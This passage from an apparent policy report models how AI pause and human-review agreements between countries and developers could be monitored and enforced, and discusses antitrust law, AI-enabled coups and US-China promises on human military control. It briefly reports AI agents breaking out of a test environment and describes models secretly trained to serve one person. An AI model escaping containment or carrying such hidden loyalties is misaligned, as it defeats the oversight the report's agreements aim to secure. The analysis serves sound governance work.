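2. If the follower accepts, each country pays η × *m* in advance. Gan sets η (eta), the cost of monitoring, at 27.
3. Each country chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or secretly advance.
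4. If only one advances, inspectors have *w* months, the response window, to find out. If they succeed, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1.0. If they fail, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other country 0.6.

A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it gets away with it (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if it doesn't (1.0 instead of 2.5). Cheating stops paying once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Because that chance is 1 − e^(−mw), the monitoring needed to deter is

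m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

Here ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is. With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032 a month. At that minimum, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breach, but their one-in-three chance of finding it within the window is enough.

The countries also have to be willing to pay. Cooperation is worth C − R = 1.5 more to each of them than racing, so the most monitoring they will accept is

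m ≤ (C − R)/η = 1.5/27 = 0.056

An agreement can work only if the monitoring needed to deter does not exceed the most that each side will pay for:

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η

The two sides of this condition are equal when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring that would deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth.

Deterrence in this sense means only that cheating leaves a country worse off on average. A country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. A 90% chance of discovering a breach within 12 months would require six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2, about twice the value of cooperation. Monitoring also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Even after both countries have signed and paid, each does best by advancing if it expects the other to advance.

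### Why the window shrinks during the pause

Both countries stop capability research during the pause, so the gap between their models stays the same, but they keep installing chips. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts in month 12 therefore has twice the research capacity of one that starts on the first day, and it needs less time to match the leader's model.

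| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed per month | Its cost to each country | What remains of the 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, each country would do better by racing for 1.0 than by paying for enough monitoring, even though nobody has cheated and the leader is as far ahead as before. An agreement that sets one standard for the whole pause has the same problem. A rule that inspectors must find any breach within ten months looks safe at the start, when a breach takes twelve months to succeed, but it is too slow by month 12, when a breach takes less than nine.

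Other assumptions move the date a good deal.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can work |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The other country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| It needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
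| The follower is six months behind but has equal computing power | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

A slow response is almost as damaging as expensive monitoring, because every month that a government spends debating the evidence or rehiring researchers uses up some of the time available to find and answer a breach. Requiring both countries to do equal safety research helps by making cooperation less dangerous, which gives them more to lose from a breach.

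More evenly matched rivals have less time to find and answer a breach. A follower with as much computing power as the leader doesn't depend on copying, so it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement could at least begin. Gan models countries, but two developers as closely matched as OpenAI and Anthropic would probably face the same difficulty.

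Gan chose the payoffs, the catastrophe probabilities and the monitoring cost for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. Gan also writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. The direction of the effects is more reliable than the numbers, because more chips make a secret programme faster under most plausible assumptions.

The length of the window also depends on what counts as a decisive advantage. Gan assumes that a country has lost once its rival overtakes its frozen model. But in his simulation of a 36-month pause, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader and still loses the race. The leader restarts on schedule with far more computing power and is first to build AI that surpasses human experts, in month 39.6. The breach is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, such as for a cyberattack or a military threat.

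### When firms hold back without a treaty

Countries in Gan's model make one choice and cannot change it, but the two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, can change speed at any moment. The firms risk disaster only while the leading firm is above a rising safety threshold. Racing means advancing at top speed, and pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold, which rises at a fraction *g* of top speed.

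Whether they race depends on three rates. A firm's own progress at top speed raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress at top speed lowers them at rate β, and λ is the risk of disaster per year of racing. (If the risk grows during the race, λ is the constant risk that would make racing equally attractive.)

| Risk | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
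| λ between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

If α is 20% a year, β is 10% and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the lower limit is 5% a year, as in the earlier example. The upper limit is 10%, because a firm that paces while its rival races gives up half of its 20%. Between the two limits, each firm would rather both paced than both raced, but it won't pace if its rival races.

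In that middle range, the firms can sustain an agreement by each pacing as long as the other does and threatening to race forever if the other breaks it. The threat is credible because a firm's best response to a rival that races is to race too.

Timing still matters, because a developer may accept a pace agreement early in a race and refuse the same agreement later. If one firm is behind, the leader has to slow down while the follower catches up, and it will do this only if safety research is close enough behind. If the leader's models are already far above the threshold, waiting would mean a long period of danger and lost growth, so the leader keeps racing.

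### How long progress can stay hidden

So far the firms have seen each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm sees its rival's internal model only when the rival releases it, after a lag *L*. A firm that breaks the agreement can therefore race for that long before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − g) × *L*, which the rival can't close because both firms go at top speed from then on.

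If the risk is below the lower limit, the firms won't pace even if the lag is very short. If it is at or above the upper limit, they can keep pacing however long the lag is, since neither wants to race. Between the limits, they can keep pacing only if the lag, *L*, is no longer than a critical value, *L*\*, at which a firm does equally well by racing in secret or by keeping the agreement.

With the rates above, a discount rate of 15% a year and a constant risk whenever models are above the threshold, their formula gives these limits:

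| Risk of disaster per year of racing | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 1.0 year |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |

These lags look long because profits, risk and discounting all run slowly in the example. If all three ran ten times as fast, each lag would be a tenth as long, and the limits in the top two rows would fall to about five weeks and two and a half months. Anthropic's six-week lag with Mythos Preview would then exceed the first limit but not the second.

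Real lags may do more harm than the model suggests. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. But a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its research, so a secret lead can grow by itself. Danger can also arise inside the company, as it did in July when agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking internal models. Both firms could gain from this, because each could then pace its development.

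Parties may need to see each other's restraint as well as breaches. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can stop for good but learn only after a random delay that the other has stopped. A firm that has stopped loses ground while it waits for its rival to notice, and it remains exposed to the danger the rival creates. If the delays are typically long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes an eventual disaster certain.

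Faster news solves this problem but can create another. Each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped, and quick confirmation reduces the risk of waiting. If each firm also suspects that the other might never stop, and trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early. Only much better monitoring restores it. An agreement that set a common stopping date, with inspectors already in both companies, would give the firms less opportunity to wait for each other.

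### When a breach looks like bad luck

Gan's inspectors never accuse an innocent country, but real evidence is noisier. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel that faces this problem. The firms agree to restrict output but can see only the market price, not each other's production. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated or that customers are buying less. So the firms set a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all abandon the agreement for a fixed time, then go back to cooperating.

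In the model, the threat of a price war deters all cheating, so every war that occurs is a response to weak demand, and the firms know this. They still have to fight, because if they forgave low prices, a firm could safely produce more and blame weak demand. In Green and Porter's example, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each war lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore fight about one war a year and spend a fifth of their time punishing one another although none has cheated. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for American railways that fixed freight prices in the 1880s.

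An oversight agreement could have the same problem. Suppose inspectors plant ten errors a month in the code that a developer's reviewers check, and the developer fails if the reviewers catch fewer than eight. Careful reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each error, and reviewers who barely look have a 40% chance. A developer with careless reviewers fails 99% of the tests, but one with careful reviewers still fails 7% of them, which gives it a 58% chance of failing at least once in a year of monthly tests.

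The parties could wait for two failures in a row before acting. The careful developer's chance of being punished in a year would drop to about 5%, and the careless one would still fail any two consecutive tests 98% of the time. But the second test takes another month, and in Gan's example one extra month of delay means the agreement stops being workable at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. If inspectors planted 50 errors a month instead of ten and set the pass mark at 70%, the parties would very rarely punish a careful developer or miss a careless one, without waiting for a second test. However, inspectors would have to write many more convincing errors.

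In Green and Porter's model, punishments end after a set time so that a false alarm doesn't destroy the agreement, but people may not stop punishing on schedule. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports an experiment in which monitoring was important in helping players who tried to collude, but permanent price wars described their behaviour better than temporary ones. An agreement among developers should probably specify how long each penalty lasts and how the parties return to compliance, so that nobody has to negotiate this during a dispute.

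### If the breach is dropping human review

Gan's game and both of Fudenberg and Koh's models are about pace. A developer can start breaching an oversight agreement much faster than an agreement on pace, since it may only have to change a setting that requires human approval. The advantage from the breach usually takes longer to build, and the time available to respond depends on how long it takes.

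Suppose two developers are level and a three-month lead would be decisive. If one drops human review and its research speeds up by 25%, it gains a quarter of a month every month and needs a year to get three months ahead. Inspectors who discover the breach after four months find it only one month ahead. If its research speeds up by 100%, it needs only three months to gain the decisive lead. The gain could also compound, because faster research produces AI that is better at research. If the extra speed starts at 25% and doubles every four months, the developer needs about six and a half months instead of twelve.

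The other developer can also respond faster than under a pause, because it can drop its own review the same day, while a country that has paused must restart its training programme. Restoring review may be much harder than dropping it. If the alarm was false, both companies have to rehire reviewers and rebuild habits of checking, so a false alarm may damage an oversight agreement more than it would a cartel.

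The time pressure in Gan's game probably applies here too. As AI systems do more work, human reviewers delay more of it, and the reward for removing them grows. If the breakout payoff in the game rose from 3.2 to 4.5 and nothing else changed, deterrence would require a 57% chance of discovery instead of 32%. The critical window would rise to about 15 months, longer than the 12 months available even at the start.

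Regulators have much longer to catch a breach by most firms that merely use AI. An insurer that secretly stops having people review claims might gain customers over several years, and a regulator who finds out late can still fine it and order it to compensate policyholders. At the other extreme, a state that lets software order an attack may gain its full advantage within minutes. Inspection after the attack is too late to help the victim, so an agreement on the use of force has to rely on prevention or on penalties that the state fears even if it wins.

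### Which threats are credible?

A threat deters only if the party that made it would still want to carry it out after the breach. Ikle divided the consequences of a detected violation into the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and measures that go further. Parties to an AI agreement have a similar range of responses.

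| Response | Would they carry it out? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the finding | Yes, because it costs little | A developer close to a decisive lead may not care |
| Keep a deposit that the party paid when it signed | Yes, if an independent body holds the money | The deposit may be small compared with the prize |
| Cut off chips or rented computing power | Doubtful unless a law compels the supplier, which would lose a customer | Chips that the party owns keep working |
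| Resume development or drop human review | Only if competing is better than waiting | It ends the restraint that the agreement was meant to secure |
| Sabotage the party's data centres | Doubtful between states, because it could start a war | An attack on the wrong evidence can't be undone |

Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals under which the United States and China would enforce an agreement by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres.

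Gan's game depends on the injured country's threat to resume development after a breach. Once inspectors have found the breach, that country gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. Restarting wins back half of strategic control. That half is worth 2, or 1.2 after allowing for the 40% chance of catastrophe. Restarting also reduces the country's payoff by 0.6 more than pausing does, and the extra danger lowers the value of survival by 0.2, for a total loss of 0.8. The threat to restart is credible because the gain of 1.2 is larger than this loss.

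The threat to answer a breach by racing stops being credible if a race is too dangerous. Gan's payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe when both countries race, but the scenario behind his catch-up times puts it at 80%. Under the scenario's risks, the injured country would rather let the cheat go ahead than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters a breach. Safety research during the pause makes a race easier to survive, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can then work until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive. Such a pause would be weakest in its first six months, even though the response window is longest then.

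The same difficulty arises with human review. In the original example of two developers, a developer whose rival has dropped review does better by dropping it too, so its threat to do so is credible. If the damage rises from 1 to 4, it does better by keeping review and the threat is no longer credible, but the rival also has no reason to drop review in the first place. The dangerous case is in between, where one developer can safely profit from dropping review but two can't, because the first to drop it can count on the other to keep it.

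Deposits avoid this problem because keeping a violator's money makes nobody less safe. In Gan's game, if a country would also lose a deposit worth 1 when inspectors caught it in time, the chance of discovery needed to deter it falls from 32% to 22%. An independent body could keep the deposit even if the proof arrived after the response window had closed, when a threat to restart would no longer work. But the parties would have to hand over the money before anyone had broken the agreement, and it would be very hard to negotiate a deposit large enough to matter to a state, or to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

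## May rival companies lawfully agree on restraint, and should they?

Deposits, inspections and penalties make developers more likely to keep an agreement, but they also make it easier to prove in court that competitors agreed to hold back. In the United States, home to five of the nine frontier developers, such an agreement may be illegal. The legal risk is greatest for an agreement on pace, probably small for sharing safety findings, and somewhere in between for a common standard of human review.

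### When an agreement between competitors is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains someone's trade, so the Supreme Court applies the law only to unreasonable restraints, as Holland & Knight explains.

If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake no more than 100 loaves a day each, bread becomes scarce and its price rises. A court would call this agreement illegal *per se*, or in itself, and would refuse to hear the bakers' reasons. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices or divide up customers the same way. If the bakeries instead agree to test their flour together for mould, a court would apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

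A joint slowdown looks a lot like the agreement on loaves, because customers would get fewer new models or get them later. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court would condemn a coordinated pause outright if it saw the pause as a restriction of output.

Good intentions rarely make an anticompetitive agreement lawful. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had refused new cases until the city paid them more. Better pay might have improved the defence their clients received, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se.

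Safety may not count as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Developers who say racing is too dangerous would be making much the same argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with them, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the transaction.

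*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also notes that courts sometimes decline to condemn an arrangement outright if they have little experience with it, or if the product couldn't exist without it. Sports teams, for instance, have to agree on the rules of the game. The first ground might cover an AI pause, which would be unfamiliar to judges, but the second would not, because developers can sell models without a pause.

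The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules, but states and customers can also sue. Customers who win receive three times their loss. If a pause cost customers $1 billion, the developers would owe them $3 billion.

### Sharing findings, reviewing work and pausing

If a developer discovers a way to make models reveal how to build a weapon, it could tell its rivals about the flaw, the test that found it and the fix. A court would probably see little harm in that. Sharing prices or release dates as well would be legally riskier. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only public ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. Access to an unreleased model can show a competitor what its rival plans to release.

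A common standard for human review resembles the technical standards that many industries write together. An open standards body could publish how long a reviewer should spend on a change and how many planted errors the reviewer should catch. If each developer decided for itself whether to adopt the standard, the legal risk would probably be modest, since the developers would still compete on price and quality.

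A binding promise to follow the standard is riskier. Review costs money and slows the work, so customers could claim that the companies had agreed to work more slowly. A ceiling on AI R&D automation is even closer to a pause. The developers would also face legal risk if they agreed to serve only customers who keep human review, because courts condemn some joint refusals to deal outright. Chip suppliers would face the same risk if they agreed among themselves to cut off a developer. Such a cutoff is one of the few penalties that could reach a company outside the coalition.

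For the coordinated pause, Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They all resume once adequate precautions are in place. The scheme can take four forms.

| Form of pause | How it works | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
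| Pausing agreement | The developers sign a contract to test, notify each other and stop | High, because a court may condemn it outright |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, whose findings about one can stop the others | In between |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

The most effective agreements would also carry the most legal risk for the companies that sign them. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but also show that competitors have an agreement and what its terms are. A developer may lawfully pause on its own, but that would achieve little.

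Felstead and Holland & Knight agree on the danger but recommend different things. Holland & Knight advises companies on how to reduce the risk under existing law. It says a court would treat a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. That advice is sound for a company, but it gives a coalition no guarantee that anyone slows down. Felstead wants to change the law so that companies can make a binding promise to slow down together.

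Holland & Knight notes that a company can admit embedded outside evaluators without coordinating with its competitors, while Felstead's mutual auditor is a case where companies do coordinate. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which probably raises no serious problem unless a bad result at one company obliges the other to stop.

On 18 September 2026 four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs use this to argue that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't claim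 that the safety concerns are fake.

The companies can reply that executives may express the same opinion without agreeing to anything. In November a federal judge in California refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from a proposed class action over the companies' collaboration, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling is procedural and doesn't decide whether any agreement existed or was illegal.

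### Safe harbours, existing and proposed

A safe harbour is a rule that protects conduct in advance if it meets certain conditions. The closest thing American developers have to one is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress passed it in 1984, after supporters argued that the fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology, and extended it in 1993. Under the Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and to standards bodies when they develop standards. Partners that notify the government can also limit their liability to the actual loss, which in the earlier example would be $1 billion instead of $3 billion.

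The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so Felstead expects it to protect developers that design safety tests together. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of products, so it probably doesn't protect a pause. It also guarantees the rule of reason only to ventures based on a contract. Holland & Knight likewise describes the protection as partial.

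| Proposal | What it would protect | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the research act | A pause that answers a specified danger, for a limited time and subject to review | The pause could still fail under the rule of reason |
| Exempt the sharing of safety information | Exchanges about loss of control, cyberattacks and biological threats | Any promise to slow down |
| Issue guidance from the two agencies | Conduct that the agencies say they won't challenge | Lawsuits by customers and states, and a change of policy |
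| Review one plan in advance | The plan the companies described to the Justice Department | The same lawsuits, and anything not in the plan |

Felstead proposes the amendment. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats, is a model for the exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption of this kind for AI, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Their exemption would also cover information about attempts by Chinese companies to copy American models.

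Guidance could come soonest. From 2000 to December 2024, the agencies had joint guidelines with "safety zones" for collaborations that were unlikely to harm competition. A collaboration qualified if its members together had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with theirs. Felstead doubts that limits like these would help frontier developers. They fit a pace agreement especially badly, because an agreement that left out enough competitors to qualify might leave out too many to be effective.

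### What American officials have said

Antitrust officials have been sceptical of an exemption and more open to guidance. In September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His predecessor Lina Khan, from the other party, also saw no reason to exempt AI from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work.

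Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, said the department might update its 2014 guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI. He promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern but said none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. OpenAI had said in September that it didn't need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety.

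The two agencies are also replacing their guidelines on collaboration, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several submissions to their inquiry ask the agencies to protect AI safety work, so the new guidelines could specify when a court should weigh the merits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. Policy may also change with new leadership, since President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the antitrust division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

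Outside experts mostly agree with the officials. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust specialists about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One objected that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to weigh a loss of competition against a gain in safety. This objection is a serious problem for any safe harbour that covers pauses, because somebody has to judge whether the model was dangerous enough to justify stopping.

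### European competition law

An American pause would also affect European customers, and the EU's rules are no more lenient. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and gives limits on technical development as an example. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in a discussion of pricing algorithms, that regulators don't need to prove a formal agreement, because a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough.

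The treaty allows an agreement if the companies can show that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions and leaves real competition in place. Joint safety research could meet these conditions. A pause would be harder to justify, because the EU's regulation on joint research cites the "quicker launch" of new products as one expected benefit to consumers.

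### What changes if a government orders it

If Congress required frontier developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Competitors may lobby for such a law together, because American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government.

Official encouragement protects companies much less than an order does. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials knew about their programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court said that this gave them no immunity. The voluntary White House accord would therefore probably not protect its signatories if they agreed among themselves to slow down. Even an order doesn't cover promises that go beyond what it requires.

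A mandate also provides enforcement that a private coalition lacks. A regulator can inspect records, impose fines and order a supplier to stop serving a violator, without relying on competitors to punish one another. The mandate can bind companies that refused to sign and those that don't exist yet. In Gan's model, laboratories bound by a common rule accept delays that each would refuse on its own. A mandate for human review can also cover banks and insurers that would never join a developers' agreement.

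Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but sees no sign that it is coming soon. A member of the Chamber's panel who supports guidance warns that Congress might write rules that technology soon makes obsolete. Another prefers regulation to any exemption, arguing that the major developers have already shown they lack the incentives to keep AI safe. Each objection applies more strongly to one kind of agreement than to the other. A capability threshold can go out of date within months, but a rule that a qualified person must approve any denial of an insurance claim should last much longer.

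### Who would profit from a safety rule?

A mandate that solves the legal problem can still create what Ferguson calls a "moat", a set of rules that keeps newcomers out of the market. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller accuses Amodei of seeking three such rules. Miller argues that only rich companies could afford independent safety tests, that a ten-person start-up couldn't comply with complex regulations, and that controls on chip exports have strengthened the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. He quotes the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand's summary of Amodei's position, "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they still propose a way to structure safety talks.

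These critics have a point, given the history of other industries. A specialist on the Chamber's panel who opposes an exemption says that companies have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. But a company can sincerely fear a danger and also profit from the rule against it, so the rule's terms are a better guide to whether it is a good one than the company's motives.

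A pause that binds only the leaders is a poor way to protect them from competition, because it gives followers time to catch up. Terms that bind outsiders, such as licences, limits on open weights and restricted access to chips, do protect the leaders. The coalition may need these terms to survive, but a cartel would want them too.

The start-up is easier to protect than Miller suggests. California's law places its heaviest duties on the largest developers, and a pace agreement could exempt small companies that don't train frontier models. But a size threshold wouldn't help a small company that builds its product on an open model and can no longer get the next version.

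Even a pause without barriers could be profitable, because developers could keep charging for their existing models and put off the cost of the next training run. Customers would be left with older models and perhaps higher prices, whether or not the danger was real.

### When few people control the most capable AI

An agreement among a few developers may also affect who holds power in a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove an old safeguard against seizures of power. In the past, people staging a coup needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Leaders who can replace soldiers and officials with AI systems may not need their consent.

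Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup using AI. The head of a government or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone at a developer could secretly train models to serve a particular person, and the armed forces might later adopt those models without knowing whom they serve. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. No one has yet staged such a coup, so the argument rests on how past coups worked and what AI may become able to do.

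An agreement could reduce this danger or increase it. An oversight agreement that keeps people in charge of force and public administration leaves in place soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. But if three executives hold all the approval keys, humans are still in control, but almost everyone except those three has lost it. A pace agreement gives parliaments and courts more time to adapt, but if it also blocks developers who are behind and open models, it makes exclusive access to the best AI more likely.

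A calculation shows why the number of developers matters. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of falling into the hands of someone who tries to seize power with its models, and each other developer has a 50% chance of being able to stop the attempt. With two developers, there is a 10% chance of at least one attempt, and an attempt succeeds half the time, so the overall risk is about 5%. With nine developers, the chance of an attempt rises to 37%, but it succeeds only if all eight other developers fail to stop it, so the overall risk falls to about 0.1%.

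The figures are invented and assume that the developers act independently. If all nine depend on the same chips or obey the same government, the eight safeguards may fail together. Each additional developer also increases the risk of accidents, since any one of them could cause a catastrophe. The safest arrangement might be a fairly large number of independent developers that all accept the same limits, but that is also the hardest to negotiate.

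### Conditions that would make abuse harder

Open membership would partly answer the charge that incumbents want to exclude competitors. Any developer that met published conditions could join, with fees and reporting duties that depend on its size. The founders could not keep out a rival that met the conditions, but they would have to deal with the difficulties of having more parties.

Outside auditors could keep developers from sharing business secrets through the agreement by collecting the data themselves and telling the other parties only whether a developer had complied. If the auditors also used fixed tests to decide when a pause begins and ends, companies couldn't prolong a pause to help their sales. Felstead thinks objective tests by an independent auditor would also strengthen the argument for applying the rule of reason. But the auditors would need a source of income that the developers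 don't control.

An expiry date would force the parties to justify the agreement again. A 12-month term would give up little if a pause becomes unworkable after about 19 months anyway, as in Gan's example. But a fixed date also gives each party more reason to cheat in the last month, when the others can no longer deter it by threatening to stop cooperating afterwards. Parties that expect this may cheat earlier. They could all reduce the incentive to cheat by deciding on renewal well before the end and leaving deposits in place for some time afterwards.

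The terms should also be limited to safety. In Felstead's example, two laboratories agree on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research, which would be ordinary price fixing. A court would also condemn outright an agreement that gave one laboratory the business customers and the other the consumers, even if they said it avoided wasteful duplication. A promise not to recruit each other's researchers might slow the race, but it would also hold down the researchers' pay.

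### Easier to agree, easier to abuse

Two developers can reach an agreement and watch each other more easily than nine can, but they can also do more damage if they abuse the agreement. How much more depends largely on whether outsiders can still compete. In 2026 the followers were only months behind, so two leaders that slowed down could hardly overcharge customers or slow the whole industry for long. If the coalition gains the power to stop outsiders, its restraint becomes more effective, but any abuse also becomes more serious. That power is therefore safer with a public regulator that courts can check than with the companies.

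To help distinguish restraint from collusion once an agreement exists, regulators could watch whether prices rise, whether new developers still enter the market, and what members do with the computing power they no longer use for training. If little of that computing power went to safety work while members' profits grew, the critics would have a much stronger case.

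## Could the United States and China hold each other to human control?

The United States and China have twice endorsed human control of military decisions, first for nuclear weapons and then for major operations, but they have published no way to check either promise. Even with only two parties, each would have to prove to the other that it was keeping its word. A country can more safely show how many chips it has than how its commanders make decisions.

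### Two promises about war

US President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point. This is a political statement with no definitions, inspections or penalties. It committed the United States to little that was new, because its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a person in the loop for such decisions. Neither government has publicly withdrawn the statement.

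The promise covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information used to make it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A country could replace officers like Petrov with software, give its president a few minutes to respond to the software's warning, and still claim to have kept the promise.

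The newer promise is broader and vaguer. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their understanding on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. One is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI ("super intelligence") is the Trump administration's name for AI. The other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

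The two commitments are very different. In a campaign of 2,000 air strikes, the first would require a person to take part in every strike that AI helps to decide. Under the second, a general could approve the campaign once and leave all 2,000 targets to software. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, points out that the US government hasn't explained which it means.

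VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's wish that AI should always remain under human control but doesn't mention the armed forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. The public therefore knows of the military promise only from an American minister's interview. The promise may still help officers in either country argue against taking people out of a decision, and it gives later negotiators terms to define.

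### A dialogue and an alert channel

Officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. They discussed it again in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They match closely, except that the American one uses the term SI for the technology.

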